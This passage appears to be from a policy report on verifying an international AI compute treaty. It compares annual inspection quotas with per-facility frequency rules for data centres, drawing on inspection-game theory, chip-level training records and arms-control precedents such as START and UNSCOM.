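Smaller runs vary much more in length. Seven models on the list used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP and took from 14 to 180 days to train. Some runs that developers disclosed in 2026 were fairly short. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained the base model of its Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in just over 30 days. The Decoder reported that the training took 33 days and cost about $20 million. Microsoft AI (2026) reported 51 hours of overhead in the main training stage of its MAI-Base-1 model, a tenth of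 the stage's total time. The stage therefore took about 510 hours, or three weeks, on 8,192 chips.

That was long enough to far exceed the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of a word). Microsoft's main stage had 35 billion parameters active at a time and used 30 trillion tokens, so it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the level at which the draft would ban training.

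Later stages of training can be much shorter. Microsoft followed the main stage with two more, the first using about a ninth as much text and the second about a two-hundredth. Then came reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,096 chips to generate the attempts and only 768 to learn from them. Generating attempts is much like answering customers' questions, so inspectors could easily mistake this stage for ordinary business.

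The final run is also a small part of a developer's work. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final run accounted for 10 percent of research computing costs at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at its rival MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. If a treaty limited only the size of each run, a government could do much of this preparation openly and would need to hide only the last few weeks of work. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some research as well.

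### How quickly a site can pass a limit

The developers of GPT-4 and Grok 3 wanted the best model they could get, so they trained for months. A government that wants to break a treaty may be content with less. The time a site needs to reach a compute threshold is:

time in seconds = threshold in FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's nominal speed that training achieves. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP per second on each H100 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, or about 37 percent of the nominal speed. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main training stage and less for reinforcement learning. The estimates below use 40 percent, which slightly favors the violator because a shorter run is harder to catch. At 20 percent, every run would take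 twice as long.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each and 40 percent utilization, they could do 3.24 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days. A site with 1.16 million H100-equivalents, roughly the size of Colossus 2, would need about 2.5 days.

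| Site size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 17 hours | 72 days | 2 years |
| 81,000 | 9 hours | 36 days | 1 year |
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 145 days |
| 800,000 | 52 minutes | 3.6 days | 36 days |
| 1.16 million | 36 minutes | 2.5 days | 25 days |

Real runs would take somewhat longer, because the formula assumes that every chip at the site is used for the run and that adding chips never lowers efficiency. But even long runs pass a compute limit early. At its average pace, Grok 3's training passed 10²⁴ FLOP after about six hours and 10²⁶ after 26 days, with more than two months left.

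### The chance of arriving during a run

Suppose inspectors visit a site at random times, on average v times a year, and a run lasts t years. Divide the run into n short intervals. The chance that a given interval has no visit is about 1 − vt/n, so the chance that the whole run has none is about (1 − vt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−vt), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one visit during the run is therefore 1 − e^(−vt).

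| Average visits a year | 2.5-day run | 30-day run | 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 2% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.7% | 8% | 22% |
| 4 | 3% | 28% | 63% |
| 12 | 8% | 63% | 95% |

The first row is the average for a site in State A under an annual quota of 18. Inspectors would need to visit the site about 28 times a year to have a 90 percent chance of arriving during a 30-day run.

Under a per-facility frequency rule, large sites get more visits, but they also finish a training run of a given size sooner. The next table gives State A's chances for a run that stops at 10²⁶ FLOP.

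| Site size in H100-equivalents | Length of run | Chance under the quota | Chance under the frequency rule | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 72 days | 6% | 18% | 12 |
| 200,000 | 14 days | 1% | 15% | 58 |
| 800,000 | 3.6 days | 0.3% | 11% | 232 |

The frequency rule makes the chance of catching a run equal across sites, but low. With the linear formula of one visit for every 40,000 H100-equivalents, the chance would be 18 percent whatever the site's size, because doubling the size doubles the visits and halves the length of the run. Spreading a run over several sites would not change the chance. To reach 90 percent everywhere, inspectors would need to make about 3,500 visits a year in State A alone, more than the IAEA makes worldwide.

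The compute threshold affects the chance of catching a training run more than the choice between the two rules does. Under the frequency rule, that chance is 0.2 percent or less at every site with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and between 70 and 86 percent with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP.

These figures also assume that an inspector who arrives during a run recognizes it. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so they can restart after a fault. Microsoft spent only 6.5 hours of its three-week run repeating work after such restarts. With a day's notice of a visit, an operator could save the model, switch the chips to an innocuous workload and resume training after the inspectors left.

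### Random or regular visits

Evenly spaced visits are more likely to catch a training run than random ones if the operator doesn't know the dates. Random visits sometimes bunch together, with two in a week and then none for months. Twelve evenly spaced visits a year have a 99 percent chance of catching a 30-day run that starts at an arbitrary moment, compared with 63 percent for random visits. With four visits a year, even spacing raises the chance only from 28 to 33 percent.

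If inspectors visited monthly, an operator would soon notice the pattern. The visits would be about 30.4 days apart, so a 30-day run could start just after one visit and end just before the next.

Choosing a random day in each month would solve only part of the problem. Suppose inspectors come on June 3. The operator knows they won't return before July 1 and starts a 30-day run on June 4. The run ends on July 3, so inspectors catch it only if the July visit falls on July 1, 2 or 3, a chance of about 10 percent. Adding 12 visits a year at completely random times would raise the chance to 66 percent. If all 24 visits came at random times, the chance would be 86 percent.

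The operator should face the same chance of a visit every day, however recently inspectors came, so that it can't time a training run around inspections. A treaty that also guarantees each site a minimum number of visits has to budget for those in addition to the random ones, since guaranteed visits do little against an operator who can predict them.

### Dresher's inspection game

When visits are limited, a violator can also watch how many remain. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analyzed this problem for the RAND Corporation while governments were arguing over inspections for a nuclear test ban. In Dresher's model, the inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as earth tremors, within a fixed time. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the model as a game played over several periods, in which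 the operator can count the inspector's visits and commits at most one violation. An inspection in the same period as the violation exposes it.

The simplest case has two periods and one inspection. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the operator complies throughout. The operator's score is the opposite. Their choices in the first period lead to these scores for the inspector:

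| | Operator complies at first | Operator violates at once |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits at once | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 at top left comes from the second period, when the operator can violate safely because the inspector has already used the only visit. If the inspector waits and the operator complies, the inspector can still visit in the second period, so the operator keeps complying.

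Neither side should be predictable. Suppose the inspector visits in the first period with probability p. If the operator complies at first, the inspector's average score is −p. If the operator violates at once, it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspector does best when these are equal, which happens at p = 1/3 and gives an average score of −1/3. By the same reasoning, the operator should violate in the first period with probability 1/3.

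If both play this way, the inspector catches the operator in one case out of nine. The operator commits an undetected violation in four and complies throughout in the other four. Half of the undetected violations happen in the second period, after the inspector has used the visit.

Dresher found a general formula for the inspector's score with n periods and m inspections. The score is −C(n − 1, m) divided by the sum of C(n, 0), C(n, 1) and so on up to C(n, m), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Over 12 monthly periods, the score is −0.85 for one inspection, −0.42 for four and −0.04 for eight. With 12 inspections the score is 0, because the inspector can visit every month and the operator complies. Monthly periods fit a site where a forbidden run takes a month, but a large site could finish one between two visits in the same month.

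The inspector's score also depends on the penalty for a caught violation. If the penalty is b times the gain from a successful violation, the score with two periods and one visit is −1/(2 + b). Raising the penalty from equal to the gain to ten times the gain improves the score from −1/3 to −1/12, while removing the penalty lowers it to −1/2. If a secret lead in AI were as decisive as Daley fears, few penalties would be large relative to the gain.

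Von Stengel also considers an inspector who publicly commits to deciding at random, with the right odds, whether to visit in each period. The operator then complies as long as any visits remain and violates once they run out. With four visits in 12 months, the inspector has a 42 percent chance of using the last one before the final month, which leaves the operator time to violate without being inspected.

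An annual quota creates the same opportunity across a whole country, since the host government can count every visit. If inspectors had used all 18 visits by the end of October, a site the size of Huawei's could complete its 36-day run before they could return in January. The treaty could instead release the quota gradually, such as three visits every two months, and let inspectors save unused visits, so that the next possible visit would never be far off.

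Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number, with a public lottery to choose when they happen. The operator could then never be sure that the visits were over, but the host would lose its guaranteed maximum. A compromise would be a lottery that averaged 12 visits a year across the whole country, with a cap of 18 that inspectors would reach in only about 6 percent of years.

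If a per-facility frequency rule sets a minimum number of visits, inspectors can always come back, so the operator gains little by counting them. A rule that allowed exactly six visits to each large site would have the same weakness as a quota, because after the sixth the operator would know that inspectors would not return until the next period.

### Evidence that lasts after the run

In Dresher's model, an inspector must be present during a violation to catch it. According to the survey *Inspection games in arms control*, later research gave more attention to material accountancy, in which inspectors compare records with the material they find. If a training run also left reliable records, inspectors could discover it long after it ended.

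If the evidence lasts for r years after a run of t years, the chance that a random visit comes in time is 1 − e^(−v(t + r)). For a 30-day run, the improvement is large:

| Average visits a year | No lasting evidence | Evidence lasts 90 days | Evidence lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2% | 9% | 28% |
| 1 | 8% | 28% | 66% |
| 4 | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| 12 | 63% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Regular visits would do even better. If records always last longer than the gap between visits, inspectors will see them all, even if the operator knows the date in advance. Yearly visits would be enough for records kept a little over a year. If inspectors spread an annual quota of 18 evenly over State A's 60 sites, the records would have to last about 3.3 years.

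The simplest lasting record is a sealed electricity meter. Epoch AI estimates that the computers at Huawei's Hohhot site can draw 170 megawatts, so a 36-day run at full power would use about 146 million kilowatt-hours. A meter would reveal such a run at a site that was supposed to be switched off, but might not at a busy site, where the chips could have used as much electricity answering questions.

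Usage records can show what the electricity was used for, as in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. To hide a 36-day run, the operator would have to give a false account of a tenth of the year's chip-hours, which would be hard to do undetected. For a 2.5-day run at the larger site, the share would be only 0.7 percent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware could issue a receipt for every job, which would provide these records without revealing the developer's secrets.

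### Shavit's stored snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how chips could record the training itself. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The system relies on a model's weights, the parameters that training gradually changes, and would work in four steps:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory. It calculates a short digital fingerprint of the copy and stores it where the operator cannot change it.
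2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
4. The developer produces a transcript to match each fingerprint. The two sides re-run short sections of it on computers they both trust, without showing the inspectors the underlying data.

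Snapshots have to be taken at random moments, because an operator who knew the times could briefly load a different model. A snapshot from before a run passes the limit can't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises to catch only runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors could make up for this by setting their own trigger at half the legal limit.

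At a single site, inspectors might need to examine very few chips. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. If the whole Hohhot site spent 36 days going from 10²⁶ FLOP to twice that, any one chip would have a 97 percent chance of holding the evidence. The site with 1.16 million H100-equivalents would need only 2.5 days, so inspectors would have to check about ten chips for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a site with 800,000 H100-equivalents could go from the limit to twice that in 52 minutes. Few chips would save a snapshot in that time, so inspectors would have to check about 640 for the same chance.

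Finding the right site takes more work. Shavit gives a formula for how many chips inspectors must sample across an owner's whole stock, based on the fraction of chips a run would need and the chance that each saved a snapshot. If State A's 12 million H100-equivalents are treated as H100 chips, inspectors would need to sample about 750 chips a month for a 90 percent chance of finding a 10²⁶ FLOP run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, so this would take nine inspectors. Finding runs as small as 10²⁴ FLOP would take more than 900 inspectors.

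The 750 chips would be scattered across State A's 60 sites. Inspecting every site monthly would take 720 visits a year, more than three times as many as the frequency rule requires. Shavit suggests that operators could instead remove the chosen servers and send them to a neutral place for inspection. A treaty that allowed this would need a quota for chips as well as visits.

Late evidence is of seriously limited use because, as Shavit points out, the owner of a forbidden model can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. With regular yearly visits, inspectors would discover a run an average of six months after it ended. A finished AI model is closer to nuclear material that a state has already turned into bomb parts than to the extra warheads in Oelrich's calculation, which left the United States time to respond.

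### How far the records can be trusted

Shavit left open the hardest technical problem, how to recognize a forged transcript. Proof of learning checks a transcript by re-running selected parts of it, but other researchers have found ways to make forged transcripts pass. A government's forgery would be even harder to detect, because the government knows the true history of the run and might spend more computing power on the forgery than on the training.

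One defense is to require developers to start every run from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, which would stop them from passing off one long run as many short ones. Another is to have them commit to their data and settings before training begins. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

The chips' records would also have gaps. The built-in software cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from keeping snapshots. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring software also cannot rely on the apparent content of data entering and leaving a cluster, because a developer could disguise a model as something harmless or generate the training data inside the cluster.

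An operator might also destroy the records or stop the chips from reporting. Baker and colleagues describe one safeguard, offline licensing, which disables some of a chip's functions unless the chip receives confirmation that its latest records have arrived. But a skilled attacker with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections. Shavit proposes physically inspecting the chips, because most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

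If the records became reliable, visits would have a narrower purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks at the largest clusters for tampering with remote monitoring. A modest annual quota might be enough for that if the records were kept until the next visit.

Most work since 2023 has produced designs and feasibility ratings without proving that the records would withstand a determined government. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. In 2026, Ansari cited Brundage and colleagues' judgment that the highest levels of assurance for AI audits, which combine short-notice visits, hardware checks and continuous monitoring, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

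## How each rule limits harassment and the loss of secrets

Inspectors who read usage logs and stored snapshots may detect a training run after it ends, but they also get closer to information the operator wants to keep private. A hostile government might want visits in order to get that information. In an inspection treaty, harassment means using visits to disrupt work, gather intelligence or single out one company rather than to check compliance.

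Inspectors' motives are usually hard to prove. Five visits in a year to a rival's leading laboratory would look much the same whether the inspectors suspected a forbidden run or wanted to slow the laboratory down. A treaty therefore has to limit how much damage a hostile inspector could do.

### What a data center has to lose

A model's weights are probably the most valuable secret, because a thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in September 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND. Companies need that level to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, and a foreign intelligence service is a much stronger opponent.

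Governments also keep secrets in these data centers. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. Inspectors who studied its chips, connections and network traffic could learn how quickly the country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

| Secret | How inspectors might learn it | Does the risk grow with more visits? |
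|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Getting access to a server or storage | Yes, but one visit could be enough |
| Layout of chips and network | Walking through the halls and tracing cables | Little, unless the site changes |
| Customers' data | Reading logs or re-running jobs | Yes, if each visit samples new jobs |
| Pace of training and frequency of breakdowns | Comparing usage records over time | Yes, because a series shows trends |
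| Military workloads | Noticing closed areas or unexplained jobs | Yes |

Visits can also disrupt a data center's work even when they expose no secrets. To read a chip's serial number, staff may have to pull a server out of its rack and interrupt the job it is running.

### When access reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why this problem can prevent a treaty. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. A treaty has to satisfy both, and each sets its own limit on monitoring.

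The watching state needs a high enough chance of noticing a violation. Suppose a secret program has a probability λ of succeeding in a given period, and monitors have a probability τ of noticing it if it fails. In the model, success is obvious at once, so cheating is discovered with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Monitors need a τ high enough that the benefits a cheat would lose if discovered outweigh what it hopes to gain.

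The inspected state, in turn, needs assurance that visits won't reveal so many weaknesses that the other side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces. This sets a maximum for τ. If the minimum is above that maximum, no degree of openness will support an agreement.

AI probably raises the minimum. A government that builds a new weapon has reason to show it off, as Coe and Vaynman assume, but one that trains a forbidden model might keep it secret. With λ at 20 percent and τ at 30 percent, cheating is detected 44 percent of the time in their model. If a successful program is no easier to notice than a failed one, that falls to 30 percent.

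The maximum depends on what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman write that the same Iraqi office was responsible for hiding Saddam Hussein's weapons programs and for his personal security, so inspectors couldn't examine one without learning about the other. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to such places, and senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons. A company that turned inspectors away to protect its model weights could face the same suspicion. If the treaty sets the limits in advance, the host can enforce them without seeming to hide something.

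Information about a state's weaknesses can be as sensitive as information about its strengths. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor large training runs. He thinks fear of spying could reinforce itself. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the treaty in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the first government's fear. Better AI analysis may make this worse, since it helps inspectors find violations but also lets them infer more from the same records. A government also has to consider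 what future systems could extract from data inspectors collect today.

An annual quota stops this cycle from raising the number of visits, but under either rule the parties can still argue over what inspectors may see on each visit. Daley proposes "filterability", which means the inspected side should be able to verify what monitors collected, kept and disclosed, so that it doesn't have to trust them to ignore everything else. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

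How much access states will accept may also change with politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible, and that states expecting deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Complaints, resistance and abuse

The clearest case of abuse comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) oversaw the country's disarmament and installed cameras at Iraqi sites. In 1996 American technicians set up equipment to send the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarizes a 1999 *Washington Post* report that the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders. The *Post* cited knowledgeable American officials and said that UNSCOM had not known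 about the antennas. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly.

The Clinton administration had already confirmed a separate operation to intercept coded radio messages from Iraq's security services. The Arms Control Association says Washington gave UNSCOM's leaders the intelligence relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq, saying the same institutions guarded both the illicit weapons and the regime. Coe and Vaynman add that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

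A cap on visits would not have removed the hidden antennas, because they worked between visits. Iraq was also a defeated country under inspections that the Security Council imposed, so its experience is a poor guide to how two powerful states would treat each other under a treaty they negotiated.

Few other cases are documented. American inspectors made about 600 visits under START I, and the main complaints concerned cost, intrusion and how to interpret the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) traces many of START I's provisions to the uncertainty and suspicion of the late Cold War. Little abuse may be known because the rules worked, or because governments kept their complaints private. New START barred inspectors from publicly disclosing what they learned unless both governments agreed.

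Sites also prepared for visits. In August 1990 the US Defense Department created a program to help military contractors protect their secrets from START I inspectors. A year later it extended the program to its own sites and to other treaties. State A would have to prepare all 60 of its data centers under either rule, because a quota of 18 lets inspectors choose any of them. Preparation would therefore cost much more per visit under the quota.

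The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of international inspections. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Daley lists disputes over biodefense, export controls and commercial confidentiality among the reasons that talks on a verification protocol failed. AI companies could raise a similar objection about confidentiality, since they would have to open their most valuable sites to people who might work for a competitor's government.

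### More visits or deeper ones

A 1951 CIA report that Coe and Vaynman quote linked the risk of losing American secrets to how frequent, thorough and unrestricted inspections were. A data center treaty could set each of these separately.

In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the breakthrough came from limiting what inspectors could see. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the United States eventually decided that it couldn't accept its own proposal either. They then agreed on much narrower access, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The United States understood that the narrower access would let the Soviet Union hide some violations.

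Soviet leaders concluded that their military was resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. Governments should be equally skeptical when a company says an inspection would endanger its secrets.

New START, by contrast, moved toward fewer but more comprehensive inspections, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The United States and Russia were apparently willing to accept more thorough inspections in return for having fewer of them.

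Tighter limits on each visit can offset the risk from more visits. Suppose, for illustration, that each visit has a 1 percent chance of exposing a serious secret. The chance of at least one loss is 17 percent over 18 visits and 88 percent over 214. If tighter limits cut the risk to 0.1 percent per visit, the chance over 214 visits would be 19 percent, about the same as for 18 visits at the higher risk.

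The depth of an inspection matters more than the number of visits for protecting secrets that someone could steal in one visit. Letting a rival's engineer plug a device into a server would be unsafe under any treaty, even once a year. The number of visits matters more for limiting disruption and for protecting secrets that inspectors could infer from patterns over time. If inspectors saw a large site's usage records every month, they could follow the pace of its experiments. Daley warns that even summary data might allow this. Inspectors who visited once every three years would learn much less about the site's current work.

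### Eighteen visits to one laboratory

A simple annual quota allows inspectors to make all 18 visits to a rival's leading laboratory. They would arrive about every 20 days, while the laboratory's domestic competitors received no visits.

A per-facility frequency rule prevents this only if it sets an exact number or a maximum, not a minimum. Even an exact rule gives a large site little relief, because it guarantees 12 visits every year. Smaller sites benefit far more, because they get one visit under the example rule, while any one of them could get 18 under the quota.

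The next table compares the burden in State A. It assumes that a full visit means ten inspectors for 24 hours, or 240 inspector-hours.

| Rule | Most visits to one large site | Inspector-hours at that site | Inspector-hours in State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual quota of 18 | 18 | 4,320 | 4,320 |
| Annual quota of 18, at most two visits per site | 2 | 480 | 4,320 |
| Frequency rule, full visits | 12 | 2,880 | 51,360 |
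| Frequency rule, two inspectors for ten hours | 12 | 240 | 4,280 |

In the last row, the frequency rule burdens State A no more than the quota does. The short visits would be long enough for counting chips, since Baker's formula gives a sample of 183 for a large site, which would leave the two inspectors about six and a half minutes per chip. They would have no time left to examine usage records, so the treaty would need longer visits for that.

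### Limits on each site and each company

A limit per site is the simplest protection. START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention both allow at most two visits a year to a site under some of their rules. New START was stricter, allowing only two bases a year to receive a second Type One inspection, according to *New START ABA*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' article-by-article analysis. Inspectors who used all ten Type One inspections therefore had to visit at least eight bases. The same rule for 18 data center visits would spread them over at least 16 sites.

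A limit on visits per site doesn't fully protect a company with many sites. If State A's leading AI company owned nine sites, inspectors could use the whole quota of 18 visits on it by visiting each site twice. The treaty could add a limit for each operator based on its share of the country's computing capacity. For instance, a company with 30 percent of the capacity might receive at most 40 percent of the visits, or seven.

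Every such limit also protects operators who cheat. Inspectors with good reason to return to a site a third time would need a challenge inspection or the operator's consent.

### Limits on what happens during a visit

New START regulated the visits themselves in detail, and much of this could be adapted to data centers.

| Subject | New START's rule | Possible rule for a data center |
|---|---|---|
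| Team size | At most ten inspectors | The same, with chip and network specialists |
| Length | Usually 24 or 30 hours, though a warhead count could take as long as necessary | 24 hours, with more time if records do not match |
| Notice of the site | Inspectors name it within four hours of reaching the country, and the host takes them there within 24 hours | The same |
| Freeze | The host restricts movement at the site within an hour of learning its name | The operator stops moving chips and deleting records |
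| Contact | Inspectors speak only through escorts, and only the host takes photographs | The operator's staff handle the servers while inspectors watch |

A short notice period gives the operator time to protect its secrets, but also to disguise a forbidden run. Freezing the records until the inspectors arrive reduces that risk by preserving evidence of the run.

Under New START, inspectors were also expected to interfere only as much as their procedures required and not to delay a site's operations. A data center treaty could let the operator choose which of several equivalent servers to take offline, once inspectors had picked the rack.

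Hosts can also abuse the rules, for example by making a visit pointless. If fewer than half of a base's land-based missiles were present, New START let inspectors leave without the visit counting toward their yearly quota. Inspectors who find most of a data center's declared chips missing should have the same right, and should probably also get an explanation.

Managed access means agreed limits on what inspectors may see, so that a site can protect secrets unrelated to compliance. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorized training run is taking place, but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. An operator might cover its network equipment while inspectors read serial numbers, or let inspectors test records on a computer both sides trust and leave with only the result.

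A covered rack may conceal a trade secret or a violation, so the treaty could require operators who refuse to show inspectors something to offer another way to answer their question. If military jobs ran in their own buildings, inspectors could also look more freely at the commercial buildings, although the military sites would still need some form of verification.

### Who chooses the sites and the inspectors

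A rival state has the strongest motive both to find violations and to harass. Choosing sites at random removes most of the opportunity to harass. If inspectors drew a site at random for each of 18 visits, a given site in State A would receive three or more visits in only about one year in 300. A lottery weighted by capacity would give each large site an average of 1.2 visits a year.

The drawback is that inspectors could no longer choose the sites they suspect, although doing so raised their chance of reaching the violating site from 30 to 72 percent in the earlier example. As a compromise, the rival could choose nine sites from its list of suspicious ones, and the other nine could be drawn by lot from all the remaining sites. The chance would then be 47 percent, and the rival could direct at most nine visits at one laboratory. A limit per site would reduce that maximum to two.

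An international body could instead choose which facilities to inspect. Coe and Vaynman say that a third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by looking at everything and reporting only whether the state complied. Both sides would have to believe that the body was impartial and that neither had infiltrated it, a condition UNSCOM failed to meet. In 1999 a UN panel recommended that the commission use UN employees wherever possible and rely less on experts lent by governments. Daley proposes a technical secretariat, governed jointly by the parties, that would compare records with chip inventories and ask for managed access when the evidence suggested a violation.

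The host will want a say in who the inspectors are, whoever sends them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains how START I handled this. Each side kept a list of up to 400 inspectors, and the other side could reject a person on it only if it had indicted, convicted or expelled them. But it could reject a proposed resident monitor for any reason, because monitors stayed longer and moved more freely, which made them a greater espionage risk.

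A data center treaty would need at least one more ground for objecting to an inspector, which is recent work for a competing AI company, because such an inspector might recognize trade secrets that a diplomat would miss. But a strict rule would exclude many of the people best able to spot a disguised training run, since they have often worked for such companies.

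## What each rule does when states hold unequal computing power

An annual quota treats all states alike, but one country holds most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. That October 2026 estimate relies on customs records. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on known chip clusters, put about three-quarters of cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China in May 2025. The methods differ too much to tell whether China's share fell.

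The gap was probably still growing in 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the customs estimate, says the United States acquired 78 percent of the new computing power in the first half of the year. It also says China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, which is more than its share of computing power because it relies more on slower chips. A treaty that counted chips instead of H100-equivalents would therefore nearly double China's share of the visits.

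China's share is smaller in estimates that count chips by owner, wherever the chips are. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies owned over 70 percent of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

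Under a per-facility frequency rule, the number of visits China receives would depend heavily on which estimate of its share of computing power is used. Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. At one visit a year for every 40,000 of them, China would receive about 25 visits if it held 5 percent, 50 if it held 10 percent and 75 if it held 15 percent. The United States would receive about 360 at 72 percent.

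Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. The owners of these chips might not want to show inspectors serial numbers that American investigators could trace to a supplier. A treaty could forbid inspectors from sharing serial numbers with export-control agencies, though the US government might see that as an amnesty for smuggling. Without some protection like this, owners might leave many of the chips out of the register, and routine inspections would miss them under either rule.

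### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger data center in Hohhot has about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceXAI's Memphis site, based on the 1.112 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated for Memphis in August 2026. Epoch AI has since raised that estimate to 1.475 million, which lowers the ratio to 5.5 percent.

Comparing these two sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. The customs estimate puts China's computing power at about 14 percent of that of the United States. Horinger also isn't the largest Chinese site. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data center at Zhangbei has had about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January.

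Under the example steps, Colossus 2 in Memphis would get 12 visits a year, or one per 123,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger would get one visit for its 81,000. But Epoch AI expects another building to bring Horinger to 104,000 in late December 2026. That would move it up a step to four visits a year, or one per 26,000 H100-equivalents, which is almost five times as many visits for its computing power as Colossus 2 would get.

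China could reasonably object to steps like these because they group all sites above 500,000 H100-equivalents together but divide smaller sites more finely. The linear formula avoids this problem, assigning about 37 visits to Colossus 2 and two or three to Horinger.

### Three unequal states

The gap is even wider among the three invented states, where State A has 88 percent of the combined capacity, State B 9 percent and State C 3 percent. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a 72-day training run. The last two rows give the chance that a randomly timed visit catches such a run, assuming that inspectors spread an annual quota evenly over a state's sites.

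| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits under the annual quota | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Visits under the frequency rule | 214 | 27 | 8 |
| H100-equivalents per visit, quota | 667,000 | 69,000 | 20,000 |
| H100-equivalents per visit, frequency rule | 56,000 | 46,000 | 45,000 |
| Chance of catching the run, quota | 6% | 21% | 51% |
| Chance of catching the run, frequency rule | 18% | 18% | 18% |

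Under the quota, the same small data center is more than eight times as likely to be caught in State C as in State A. Under the frequency rule, State A gets 214 of the 249 visits (86 percent), slightly less than its share of the capacity.

### Equal states or equal scrutiny

Each rule is fair in a different sense. The annual quota gives every state the same obligations, so no government can complain that the treaty singles it out. The quota also gives a state no reason to understate its capacity, because declaring more chips doesn't bring more visits.

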